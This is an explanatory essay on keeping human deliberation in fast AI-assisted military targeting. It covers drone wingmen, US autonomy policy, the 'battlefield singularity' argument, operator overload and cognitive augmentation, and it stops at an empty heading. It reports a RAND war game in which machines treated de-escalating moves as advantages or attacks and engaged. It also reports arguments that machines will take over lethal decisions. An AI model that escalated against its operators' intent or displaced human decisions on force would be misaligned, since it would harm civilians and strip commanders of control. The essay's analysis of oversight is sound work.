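# Speeding up human operators or slowing down machines to preserve deliberation in combat

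## What are the choices when weapons act faster than people can decide?

Armed forces increasingly use software to find, identify and rank targets, and some of their weapons can select and attack a target without further human input. These systems can work at machine speed, meaning that they sense, choose and act too fast for a person to examine each decision. A military that wants people to keep deciding on the use of force can try to speed up its operators with drugs, brain stimulation or brain-computer links, or it can slow down its machines by building in delays and stages at which they must wait for a person. Critics raised this problem at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

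Christian Enemark's *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) examines the military ethics of putting a fighter pilot in charge of five armed drones. The pilot tells the drones where to fly and what to look for rather than steering them or pointing their sensors, but can take over from the software if necessary. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, compared the job to that of a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. As the drones search, their software sends back lists of possible targets.

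As a hypothetical example, if five drones each proposed one target a minute and a careful check took thirty seconds, the pilot could check only two of the five proposals each minute, even without having to fly the jet. The other three would have to wait or go through unchecked. Enemark gives the example of a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly tagged as a threat, which the pilot might miss.

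Flying five drones with one jet is still some way off, but the Air Force has begun buying the aircraft. Air Force Materiel Command announced contracts in June 2026 to develop and produce the first generation of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the Air Force ultimately wants 1,000 of them, according to Hodge Seck (2026), in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*. Testers at Eglin Air Force Base have already flown an F-15E and an F-16 alongside two XQ-58 drones under autonomous control. Their main aim was to learn how much work it is for a pilot to manage autonomous teammates and how well the pilot still follows the situation, as Aerospace America reported in *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*. The test had only one drone for each jet, which is less demanding than five.

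Enemark distinguishes three responses to the pilot's problem. One is to hand the decision to the machine. An executive at Raytheon described something like this in 2022, when he imagined a pilot sending drones close to an enemy position to "just fire at will". Engineers working on Tempest, a British, Italian and Japanese fighter, have reportedly planned a partial version, in which helmet sensors would let the software take over when the pilot is overwhelmed or unconscious.

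Alternatively, designers can slow the machine so that it never produces output faster than a person can take it in. They might cap the rate at which the drones propose targets. They might also add a pause point, where the system must wait for a set time or a specified human action before it continues.

The remaining option is augmentation, which means using drugs, brain stimulation or neural interfaces to improve an operator's alertness, perception or speed of response. Enemark focuses on the brain-computer interface (BCI), which turns brain signals into commands and, if two-way, also sends information into the brain. A BCI could save the time a pilot now spends reading screens and moving their hands, but Enemark ultimately opposes using it for this purpose.

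In the invented example, either limiting the machine or improving the human would let the pilot check every target. Each drone could propose a target only once every 150 seconds, or the pilot could cut each check from thirty seconds to twelve. The calculation doesn't show whether a twelve-second check would still be the same kind of check.

### The decision cycle and the person's place in it

Military writers usually discuss speed in terms of a cycle that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed from the 1970s onward. A combatant observes the situation, orients (interprets the observations in light of training, experience and prior belief), decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation and the cycle starts again. They call it the OODA loop, after the initials of the four steps. Boyd thought that the side that completes the cycle faster gains a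 compounding advantage, because its slower opponent keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists.

In the drone case, sensors do the observing, and software does much of the orienting by classifying and ranking objects. The pilot decides, and a drone acts. Automation therefore shortens every stage except the pilot's decision. If observing, orienting and acting once took four minutes in total and the decision took thirty seconds, the decision accounted for 11% of the cycle. If automation cuts the other stages to ten seconds in total, the same thirty-second decision accounts for 75%. The decision is then the obvious place to look for further time savings, even though the pilot is no slower than before.

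The software also limits the pilot's role in the decision. If it misclassifies an object, the pilot starts from that error, and if it fails to flag an object at all, the pilot never gets to decide about it.

People can play three roles in this cycle. A person "in the loop" must approve each action before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches and can veto. A person "out of the loop" takes no part in the engagement beyond, at most, switching the system on. If the person does nothing, perhaps because of distraction, confusion or a lost radio link, a weapon with someone in the loop holds fire, but one with someone on the loop attacks.

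US policy draws similar lines under different names. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains these definitions:

| Position of the person | Category in the directive | What the weapon may do |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Select and engage targets itself, while an operator can step in and end the engagement |
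| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without operator supervision | Select and engage targets after activation with no further operator input |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator still decides which targets to engage. An operator who picks a target from a list compiled by software still counts as having selected it. A "specific group" of targets must be a particular one, such as a given formation of tanks, because an order to attack any tank of a given model leaves the selection to the weapon.

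Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that people routinely confuse these categories, and the drone wingmen show how that can happen. Enemark places them among operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which would put the pilot on the loop. According to an Air Force release on DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, a human retains authority over weapons release throughout development and testing, which sounds more like a pilot in the loop. Both may be right, since Enemark describes a future concept and the release describes a current test programme. A Pentagon official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" with autonomous capabilities. Taken strictly, that contradicts the directive, which provides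 for weapons that need no operator input after activation. Perhaps the official meant only that some person activates the weapon and is responsible for the result.

### Meaningful human control and "appropriate" judgment

A person can be in the loop and still have little control over the weapons. For example, a pilot who must approve every shot but has half a second for each has almost no influence on what the drones attack.

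Under the standard of meaningful human control, a person can be responsible for a use of force only if they have enough information, time and power to intervene. It would be odd to hold a pilot to account for a strike on an airliner that the pilot had no means of recognising and no time to prevent. If nobody else is answerable either, the result is what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a "responsibility gap". Enemark stresses that there must be time to override the machine before an error does its harm. That could mean time to check whether the software has tagged a target correctly or to review its estimate of the likely damage.

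Under the directive, the US Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed so that both commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This standard differs from meaningful human control in three important ways. First, it concerns design, so a system can comply by making judgment possible, whether or not a particular operator exercises any. Second, it covers commanders as well as operators, so the relevant judgment can take place when a commander sends the weapon out, perhaps hours before it fires. Third, it sets no minimum. Enemark reads "appropriate" as rejecting the idea that any human involvement will do, and also as admitting that the right amount varies with the circumstances, so that there can be too much as well as too little.

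How much human judgment is appropriate in a given case remains open, because the directive's glossary does not define the term. NOTUS noted that a Senate defence bill under discussion in 2026 repeats the phrase without defining it either. The directive does require interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive may also change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June to issue an update, but the department does not appear to have published one.

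The American, British and NATO phrases differ less than their wording suggests. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares them and concludes that they are "siblings". All of them presuppose the same law, under which attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and must take precautions. British policy even combines the vocabularies, by promising meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Still, governments evidently think the wording matters. Forty-two states endorsed meaningful human control in a joint statement to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025. Australia, which has co-sponsored papers there with the United States and the United Kingdom, was not one of them.

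### Telling deliberation from ratification

Both standards need a way to tell deliberation from mere ratification. Deliberation is weighing the facts and alternatives of a particular case, so that different facts could have led to a different decision. Ratification is approving a machine's recommendation when the person would have approved it even if it were wrong. The two can look the same to an observer because both end with a person pressing a button.

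A workable test has four conditions. A reviewer deliberates if the reviewer:

1. has information about the target that is independent of the machine;
2. has time to consider an alternative, such as waiting, or the possibility that the aircraft is civilian;
3. has the power to stop the action;
4. would have decided differently on different facts.

A human check is more independent when the operator has evidence from a source the software did not use. If a drone's software labels an object as hostile from its camera feed, showing the pilot that label and a confidence score adds no independent evidence. Showing the video helps a little, because the pilot may read it differently, but a misleading image can mislead both the pilot and the software. A transponder signal or the jet's own radar would be better. The operator also needs the power to refuse, which requires both a working switch and the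 standing to use it. An operator who expects punishment for every refusal has less of that power, even if the switch works.

The fourth condition is the heart of the test, and nobody can observe it in a single case. Nor do overall approval figures help much. Imagine software that is right 95 times in 100. A reviewer who catches every error and wrongly rejects nothing approves 95% of its recommendations. A reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Those figures are close together, yet one reviewer stops all the mistaken attacks and the other stops none. The comparison that matters is between two conditional rates:

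P(approve | recommendation right) and P(approve | recommendation wrong).

If a reviewer rejects wrong recommendations no more often than sound ones, the review isn't distinguishing between them. This is true even of a reviewer who rejects one in ten at random, though the rejection rate would make that reviewer look sceptical. To measure the difference between the two rates, a military has to know which recommendations were wrong, and the simplest way is to plant some wrong ones in an exercise. Such an exercise could reveal automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

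The article on The Cove contains a scenario to try the test on. An Australian commander receives a recommendation to strike, with a confidence score of 0.94, from a model supplied by a coalition partner. The partner's intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours building a picture of the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. The commander asks the legal officer whose standard applies, puts one improvised question to the partner's intelligence staff, and authorises the strike, which turns out to be clean.

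It is unclear whether the commander deliberated. The commander had the power to refuse and spent some of the ninety seconds asking questions. Independent information is harder to find, because the people who answered the commander's question belonged to the cell that had built the case. The clean result is not evidence either way, since a commander would approve a correct recommendation whether deliberating or merely ratifying it. The article suggests a script of five questions for legal officers, including whether the target is lawful on verification held "independent of the AI" and what the commander would want to know given ten more seconds. A commander who has no answer to the first of these fails the test's condition on information, however the strike turns out.

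The test applies whether the person is in the loop or on it. A pilot in the loop may keep approving the machine's choices without deliberating, while an officer on the loop who has several minutes, a separate sensor and a veto may deliberate well.

### The time budget

How much people can deliberate depends first on the time budget, which is the time between when a decision can first be made and when it is too late to matter. This budget varies enormously between kinds of combat.

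Missile defence involves some of the shortest decision times. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds. If the radar needs ten seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs twenty to reach a safe distance from the ship, the crew has about 53 seconds to decide. At 900 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 28 seconds, which is less than the thirty seconds the radar and interceptor need, so even a more alert crew would have no time to decide.

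The Cove's ninety seconds is slightly longer. Planned strikes on fixed targets allow the most time. American planners normally begin work on a day's air operations about three days ahead, which leaves time to consult lawyers, seek more intelligence and drop a target from the list.

The number of decisions matters as much as the hours available. A staff that handled 1,000 targets in three days, one at a time and around the clock, would have a little over four minutes for each. The Department of Defense recognises both pressures in its directive, which exempts certain operator-supervised defences from senior review if they exist to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves little time for a decision, while a saturation attack divides the available time among many decisions. The exemption covers only local defence of places such as crewed ships and occupied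 bases, and defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. The weapons may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people.

Engineering can slightly lengthen or shorten the time available for a decision. Enemark points out that a satellite link to a distant drone operator adds a few seconds of delay. A pilot flying close to the drone avoids that delay. The time to decide can also extend past launch. If the pilot can divert a missile in flight, they can still decide what to do when a civilian walks into the target area, as long as there is time for the diversion to work.

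When there is almost no time to decide at the moment of attack, a person can still deliberate beforehand. Advance authorisation means deciding before an engagement which targets a system may act against without further approval, and where and when it may do so. The captain in the example cannot examine each incoming missile, but can spend an hour considering whether to switch the defences to automatic, in which sector and for how long. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended must break off or obtain further operator input. The captain cannot, however, weigh facts that arise only after the decision, such as an airliner straying into the sector ten minutes later.

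## Has combat become too fast for human decisions?

The ship's captain in the last example has no time to decide how to respond to a missile that arrives in 28 seconds. Some military writers expect most combat to become like this. They use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which human thought can no longer keep pace with combat. If they are right, a force that slowed its machines would lose, and a force that sped up its operators would only delay the point when people can no longer make the decisions.

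### Where the idea came from

In March 2016, Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college in Nanjing, wrote about a "singularity" in warfare on the website China Military Online. Chen expected AI and closer integration of people with machines to speed up combat until the human brain could no longer follow it. People would then have to "give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". The translation is from Paul Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

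That same month the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study of Chinese military writing, describes how strongly the match impressed Chinese officers, who held high-level seminars about it. She thinks the match influenced their thinking about AI more than any war did. That is some reason for caution, because Go players, unlike combatants, see the whole board and take turns.

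Chen expected people to keep a role in war. In Kania's summary, commanders would move from being in the loop to being on the loop, keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, and people would plan, administer and command.

Kania attributed the idea only to "certain" thinkers, found no agreed Chinese doctrine on AI in war, and thought an early move to full autonomy unlikely. She also saw that Chinese command culture could either encourage or discourage autonomy. Senior officers who distrust their subordinates might like to replace them with machines, or they might be just as reluctant to delegate to machines.

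Some later writing was less cautious. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, wrote that China "seems to be actually planning for this moment". An article by one officer at a command college and some open discussion among the officer's colleagues are weak evidence of a plan. Kania also shows that Chinese officers had been studying American programmes closely, so American writers who cite those officers are partly repeating American forecasts.

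Scharre has done the most to keep the idea in circulation, and his version is the most alarming. He worries that people could lose control of escalation and of when a war ends, as well as the movements of individual units. But he calls this unlikely in the near or even medium term. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that reaching the point where the speed of war strains or exceeds human limits "might take several decades". *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), which his think tank, CNAS, published to advertise the interview, suggests more urgency and says we are "hurtling toward" the singularity.

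In the United States, John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, reached a similar view in a July 2017 article on what they called "hyperwar" for *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's scenes of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. In a later book, published by Husain's company, Husain and Allen define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that the cycle takes almost no time.

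Husain and Allen give two main reasons. The first is that people decide slowly, tire, and fall back on instinct when tired. Software doesn't tire and can be copied, so a military could have a practically unlimited supply of decisions. The second is coordination. A small force can beat a large one if it concentrates at a point faster than the enemy can reinforce it, and machines could make this possible by directing many sensors and weapons at once. People would still give broad instructions. In *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), they later urged the United States to reorganise its forces around safer and more explainable AI to keep its lead.

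### The argument in steps

The two versions share an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. As machines take over sensing, planning and acting, the pace of combat rises.
2. People can weigh only so many decisions, and only so fast, and combat will pass that limit.
3. A force that waits for a person at each decision will lose to a force that does not.
4. Armed forces will not accept defeat as the price of keeping people in charge of each decision.
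5. So people will give up most decisions in combat.

The first premise is hard to dispute as a description of the trend. The fourth is a prediction about politics, and a government could falsify it by refusing. American officials have said that they do refuse, more or less. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in 2023 that there is "always a human responsible for the use of force". Her promise is weaker than it sounds, because a person can be responsible for a use of force without having decided on each shot. Competition makes refusal harder. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that there was an arms race in AI, but counted faster warfare and the loss of human control among the risks of military competition.

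The second premise combines two limits, on how quickly a person can make one decision and on how many decisions a person can make in a day. These are different problems, because a military can deal with the second by assigning more people. Husain and Allen mention both in a single sentence, as if they were the same.

### The overloaded operator

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, make a version of the argument that doesn't need the fourth premise. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, published no later than December 2024 in the college's online journal, War Room, they claim that even a military that sincerely keeps people in the loop will end up letting machines decide.

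Hill and Gerras criticize the official American view that AI will assist commanders and not replace them. On this view, people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, so the two together will outperform either alone. They think the conclusion doesn't follow, because performance also depends on the conditions in which people decide, and even someone with good judgment is not much use without time to decide.

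Overload develops in three stages. First, more sensors, more autonomous weapons and more complicated networks increase the number and difficulty of decisions. Decisions then arrive faster than people can make them, and even small delays do damage because each later decision rests on older information and the machines fall out of step with one another. Finally, people improvise to clear the backlog, because in the worst conditions everyone else is too overloaded to help and military culture discourages giving up.

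Hill and Gerras expect three kinds of improvisation. One is that operators may bundle decisions by approving many recommendations at once. Someone with forty vehicles on the screen might approve "the convoy" without looking at each one, and miss an ambulance among them. The operator is then on the loop in practice, though everyone still describes the system as having a person in the loop.

They may also accept the machine's recommendations without the checks that procedure requires. The software, which was supposed to inform the decision, then makes it, and they only ratify it.

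The least familiar possibility is that operators change the system's settings without permission. They might mark urgent decisions as routine and pass them to someone junior, ask for a summary instead of the full data, let the software handle more cases alone, or give themselves longer to respond. Hill and Gerras object that any of these changes can upset other parts of a tightly connected system, where small errors spread quickly. They are probably right about unauthorised changes. But a pause point also gives the operator longer to respond, and designers who planned for it could adjust the rest of the system to fit.

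Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal systems that decide without human intervention are "probably inevitable". They suggest that a machine built to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using a machine that only gives advice.

This is a better argument than the original because it describes how people could lose control without deciding to give it up, but the evidence for it is slight. Hill and Gerras rely mostly on its plausibility and on a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. The one study they describe found that people judged job applicants as less human when they thought an algorithm had selected them, which has little to do with overload. Their examples from war are remarks by Israeli officers about targeting software in Gaza.

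In that scene, Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap every chocolate that passes on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, clothes and hats. The supervisor comes back, sees that no unwrapped chocolate has got through, and orders the belt to go faster.

The comparison is apt, but it doesn't support the word "inevitable". The supervisor could slow the belt or hire four more wrappers, but she doesn't because the cheating has hidden the problem from her. Hill and Gerras assume that their operators cannot slow the "decision clock", but whether anyone else can depends on why time is short.

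### Time that is scarce by nature and time made scarce by choice

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Time is inherently scarce when the situation leaves little of it, as when a nuclear missile will land less than thirty minutes after launch. Scarcity is induced when commanders press people to keep up with the machine's output. The paper's example of induced scarcity involves the Israeli software that Hill and Gerras also cite.

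Consider inherent scarcity first. Let *d* be the distance at which a ship detects a missile, *v* the missile's speed, and *s* the time the ship needs to establish a track and get an interceptor out. The time left for a decision is

*d*/*v* − *s*.

The formula gives a result below zero for the faster missile in the earlier example. It doesn't include crew size, so when one officer has 28 seconds, ten officers watching the same missile also have 28 seconds, and probably less once they talk to each other.

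Better equipment can help, since *d* and *s* depend on the ship's sensors and weapons. If an aircraft further out detected the missile at 75 kilometres, the flight would take 83 seconds and the captain would have 53 of them. A military can therefore reduce inherent scarcity by buying the best sensors it can afford, although an enemy can increase it again by buying a faster missile. Nobody on the ship can change it on the day of the attack.

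Extra people help when many slower missiles arrive together. Suppose ten come in at 300 metres per second, leaving 53 seconds for decisions. One officer would have about five seconds per missile, while ten officers handling one missile each would all have the full 53 seconds.

Induced scarcity is different. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets a day. At 20 seconds per target, one person can review them all in about 5.6 hours, which fits in a single shift. At ten minutes per target, the reviews take about 167 hours of work a day, which requires seven reviewers on duty at all times.

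Keeping seven posts filled day and night takes about thirty people on forty-hour weeks, or fewer on wartime shifts. That is a small staff compared with the crews, mechanics and munitions needed to strike anything like 1,000 targets a day. A military that allows 20 seconds for each target has therefore made a staffing decision that the speed of modern combat did not force on it.

The example does not prove that seven people are enough. The numbers leave several difficulties:

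- Seven reviewers can clear 1,008 targets a day, which leaves almost no slack. If 100 recommendations arrived at once, the last would wait well over two hours for a decision. That is harmless if the target is a bunker and useless if it is a missile launcher about to drive away.
- Reviewers need training and independent information. A military can't produce either overnight, and ten minutes spent rereading the software's own summary would not amount to deliberation.
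- Software output can grow much faster than a staff. At 100,000 recommendations a day the same check would need almost 700 reviewers on duty, and around 3,000 people in all.

The number of targeting decisions is a less serious problem than it looks while weapons are scarce, because nobody needs to review a target that no one can strike. Cheap drones would make weapons less scarce. If a force could attack 100,000 things a day, the number of decisions would become a problem.

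Adding reviewers also fails to prevent delay when decisions depend on one another. Suppose that each of six strikes depends on the result of the one before. A ten-minute check on each adds an hour to the operation, however many reviewers there are, because the second check can't begin until the first strike is over. Hill and Gerras's argument about accumulating delays is most persuasive for sequences like this, but it doesn't apply to a list of 1,000 separate buildings, which reviewers can check at the same time.

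Nuclear warning is a harder case than either example. Supporters of using AI there hope that processing sensor data faster will leave leaders more of their thirty minutes. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people must then spend time checking the software. A good average record doesn't reveal whether a particular alarm is false. Software can make mistakes that no human observer would make, and it is often unclear why it reached a result. In an invented example, software identifies a launch three minutes sooner but officers need five minutes to confirm the result, so leaders have two minutes less than before. Leaders could instead gain time, since officers must check warnings from older systems too. Still, faster software doesn't necessarily give the people who use it more time.

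### Where the premise holds

The claim that combat is too fast for human decisions is therefore true of some kinds of combat and false of others:

| Kind of combat | What limits the time | Do more people help? | Is it too fast for a person to weigh each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against very fast missiles | The missile's flight | No | Yes |
| Defence against a large swarm | The flight, and the number arriving together | Partly | Often |
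| Strikes on moving targets | How long the target stays in reach | Partly | Sometimes |
| Nuclear warning | The missile's flight, under thirty minutes | Slightly | No, but the margin is thin |
| Planned strikes on fixed targets | Mostly the attacker's own schedule | Yes | No |

In the first row, deliberation has to happen before the engagement or not at all. In the last row, when a commander says there was no time to deliberate, it is usually because the plan didn't allow any. The middle rows depend on the particulars and could change. Scharre thinks swarms could become the main way of fighting, though he puts this decades away, if it happens at all. Thousands of units would spread out and converge across a whole battlefield, and he points out that human defenders would struggle to follow them. Much more of war would then belong near the top of the table.

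When time is inherently short, operators are under pressure whatever the rules say. Hughes, who flew A-10 attack aircraft, expects that swarms and hypersonic weapons may make human approval "a foregone conclusion". Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, sees operators already shifting from in the loop to on the loop as AI becomes faster and more capable. This shift is hard to avoid in missile defence, but that does not justify making it for a target list.

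### Is speed overrated?

So far the third premise has gone unchallenged. Perhaps the faster side doesn't usually win.

James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that the enthusiasts have misread Boyd's loop as a simple race through four steps. Boyd's fuller account centres on orientation, which, he wrote, "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". If a force has a false picture of the situation, going through the loop faster will only make it act on that mistake sooner.

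Johnson accepts that automation is generally useful where information is good and the judgment fairly predictable, as is often the case in missile defence at sea. He argues that war as a whole is different because the enemy reacts, small events have large effects, and fighting and politics keep changing each other. Commanders need to understand intentions and adapt to unprecedented events. He concludes that AI makes human judgment more important. He also doubts that militaries can confine the effects of automation to the tactical level, since a minor clash that machines handle badly may become a political crisis.

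Johnson wrote in 2022, and the parts of his case that rest on what machines cannot do have held up less well than his reading of Boyd. Better orientation also does not help a captain who has only 28 seconds. His point is strongest for campaigns and crises, where the side that decides an hour later but understands the situation may well do better. Other critics go further, saying that Boyd's loop offers few lessons outside air combat. They have in mind insurgencies, civil wars and nuclear standoffs, where it is hard to say what finishing the cycle first would achieve.

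China also has sceptics. Kania cites a 2017 article on China Military Online that warned AI is not "all powerful" and said the army should apply it where it has an actual military need.

Speed can also be harmful in itself. Hughes describes a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that simulated a confrontation involving people and machines. When a human player pulled forces back to reduce tension, the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to pursue. When a player moved forces forward as an obvious show of resolve, without hostile intent, the machines tended to treat the move as an imminent attack and engage. A slower response would have left time for someone to ask what the other side meant. The game took place in 2020 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how current models would respond to the same moves.

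It does, however, expose a gap in the third premise, which is only about who wins the engagement. Governments usually fight for some further purpose, and they need to be able to stop. If Scharre is right that people could lose the ability to choose when to end a war, a force could win every exchange at machine speed and still fail to get the result it went to war for.

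## How much faster can augmentation make an operator?

The pilot with five drones could keep up if each check took twelve seconds instead of thirty. Whether augmentation can achieve this depends on what the pilot does in those thirty seconds, because drugs, electrodes on the scalp and implants in the brain act on different parts of a response.

### The stages of a response

Suppose a video clip of a possible target appears on the pilot's screen, and the pilot must press one button to attack or another to refuse. The pilot has to see the clip, accumulate evidence about whether the object is military or civilian, choose once the evidence seems good enough, and move a finger.

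| Stage | What might shorten it |
|---|---|
| Perceiving | Clearer displays, or a two-way BCI |
| Accumulating evidence | Brain stimulation, or stimulants if the operator is tired |
| Choosing | Pressure to hurry |
| Moving | A BCI that replaces the hand, or better hand and body controls |

Psychologists often describe the two middle stages with the drift-diffusion model. Imagine a running score that starts at zero. Evidence for attacking pushes it up, evidence against pushes it down, and random noise jolts it both ways. The person attacks if the score reaches an upper threshold, *a*, and refuses if it reaches a lower one, −*a*. The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the score moves towards the correct answer, and *s* is the size of the noise. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give the standard results:

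error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²)

The second formula follows from the first. If a fraction *E* of decisions are wrong, the average final score is *a*(1 − 2*E*), counting the correct threshold as positive. The score rises by an average of *v* per unit of time, so a decision takes an average of *a*(1 − 2*E*)/*v*.

With *s* = 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

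| Operator | *v* | *a* | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| Threshold halved | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Drift doubled | 2 | 1 | 2% | 0.48 |
| Drift doubled and threshold halved | 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.19 |

An operator who lowers the threshold, *a*, decides sooner but makes more than twice as many wrong decisions. An operator with a higher drift, *v*, decides both sooner and more accurately. Faster movement shortens only the time spent sensing and moving, and leaves *v* and *a* unchanged. *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks* calls this the non-decision time, and it is added to the times in the table.

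The last row shows that an operator can use better judgment to decide faster. At a fixed error rate, decision time is inversely proportional to the square of the drift, so doubling the drift makes decisions four times as fast. Cutting a check from thirty seconds to twelve without more mistakes would require about 58% more drift, assuming the pilot spends the whole check accumulating evidence.

Colleagues can have the same effect. Srivastava and Leonard extend the model to groups whose members share evidence as they gather it. In the ideal case, four people with independent views who pool their evidence instantly could match the last row of the table without augmentation. Real teams would do worse, because talking takes time and people who watch the same video tend to make the same mistakes.

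The model works best for quick choices between two options, such as judging which way dots are moving on a screen. A pilot who radios to ask whether an airliner is off course is doing something more complicated. Still, the model shows that when augmented operators respond faster, nobody can tell whether they judged better or just hurried unless the researchers also report errors.

### Brain stimulation and stimulants

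Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current through the scalp to make the brain cells underneath more or less likely to fire. Militaries like it because it is cheap, portable and doesn't require surgery.

In *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Multitasking Throughput Capacity*, Nelson, McKinley and colleagues (2016) tested tDCS on 20 people at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. They did four tasks at once on one screen: watching lights and dials, retuning radios, keeping a drifting cursor inside a circle and managing the levels in a set of tanks. The workload rose every four minutes. Ten people received thirty minutes of current over the left prefrontal cortex, an area involved in attention and working memory. The other ten received a thirty-second sham that felt similar. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received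 which.

Nelson and colleagues measured how much information each person handled correctly, in bits per second. The sham group levelled off near 1.0 and the stimulated group near 1.3. When the screen supplied 2.0 bits per second, the stimulated group handled about 24% more than the sham group. If that gain carried over to target checks, the pilot's thirty-second check would take about 24 seconds, which is still twice the time that five drones allow.

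There is reason to doubt that the gain would carry over. Most of it came from the lights, dials and tanks, which mainly test sustained attention. The "targeting" task involved keeping a cursor in a circle, not choosing targets, and the groups differed significantly on it only at the two lightest workloads. The stimulated group was also ahead from the start, handling 89% of the information at the lowest workload, compared with 76% for the sham group. With only ten people in each group, the stimulated group may just have contained better multitaskers, though Nelson and colleagues think the current took effect within four minutes.

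The case for stimulation is stronger for long, dull shifts. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work from their laboratory in which tDCS preserved vigilance for about six hours, working twice as well as caffeine and lasting three times as long. That would be useful to a sentry or a drone crew working overnight, but it doesn't make a rested pilot faster.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance* (Nadler, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and marked only two as specifically military, both by Nelson's group. Two experiments used similar tasks and stimulated the same region at the same strength, but reached opposite conclusions about whether the current made it easier to switch between tasks. In a third, which used a video game about commanding a warship, some kinds of stimulation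 made weak players worse and none had a significant effect on strong ones. Nadler and colleagues are more hopeful about stimulating the left prefrontal cortex of people doing two tasks at once.

When two signals arrive close together, people respond to the second one late, probably because the brain selects only one response at a time. This limit matters for a pilot with several drones, and moving the hand faster would not remove it. Several of the six experiments on this delay that used transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) found some improvement, typically in reaction times or errors on laboratory tasks involving letters, colours or tones.

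Stimulation may also encourage haste. Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement*, gave 27 active-duty US soldiers both real and sham current on different occasions. With real current, the soldiers were faster and more accurate at matching symbols to digits, as they would be with a higher drift. On a sustained-attention test, men reacted faster and women became better at telling targets from non-targets. But one form of the current worsened working memory, and the form that usually excites brain cells increased risk-taking. The risk measure was a one-minute choice between smaller sums of imaginary money now and larger ones later, so it is weak evidence of whether a soldier would fire too soon. With many tests on few people, some of the differences, good and bad, could also be due to chance.

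Stimulants, the oldest kind of augmentation, mostly restore performance lost to fatigue. In the model, fatigue lowers the drift and caffeine brings it back towards normal. A rested pilot who needs thirty seconds for a check would still need about thirty after a strong coffee, while software can process a new image in a fraction of a second. Nelson and colleagues describe the benefits of caffeine and other drugs as short-lived, with side effects that can impair alertness and mood. Duffy and colleagues note that many military personnel regularly exceed 400 milligrams of caffeine a day, which puts them at risk of tremors and insomnia.

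### Detecting what the brain has noticed

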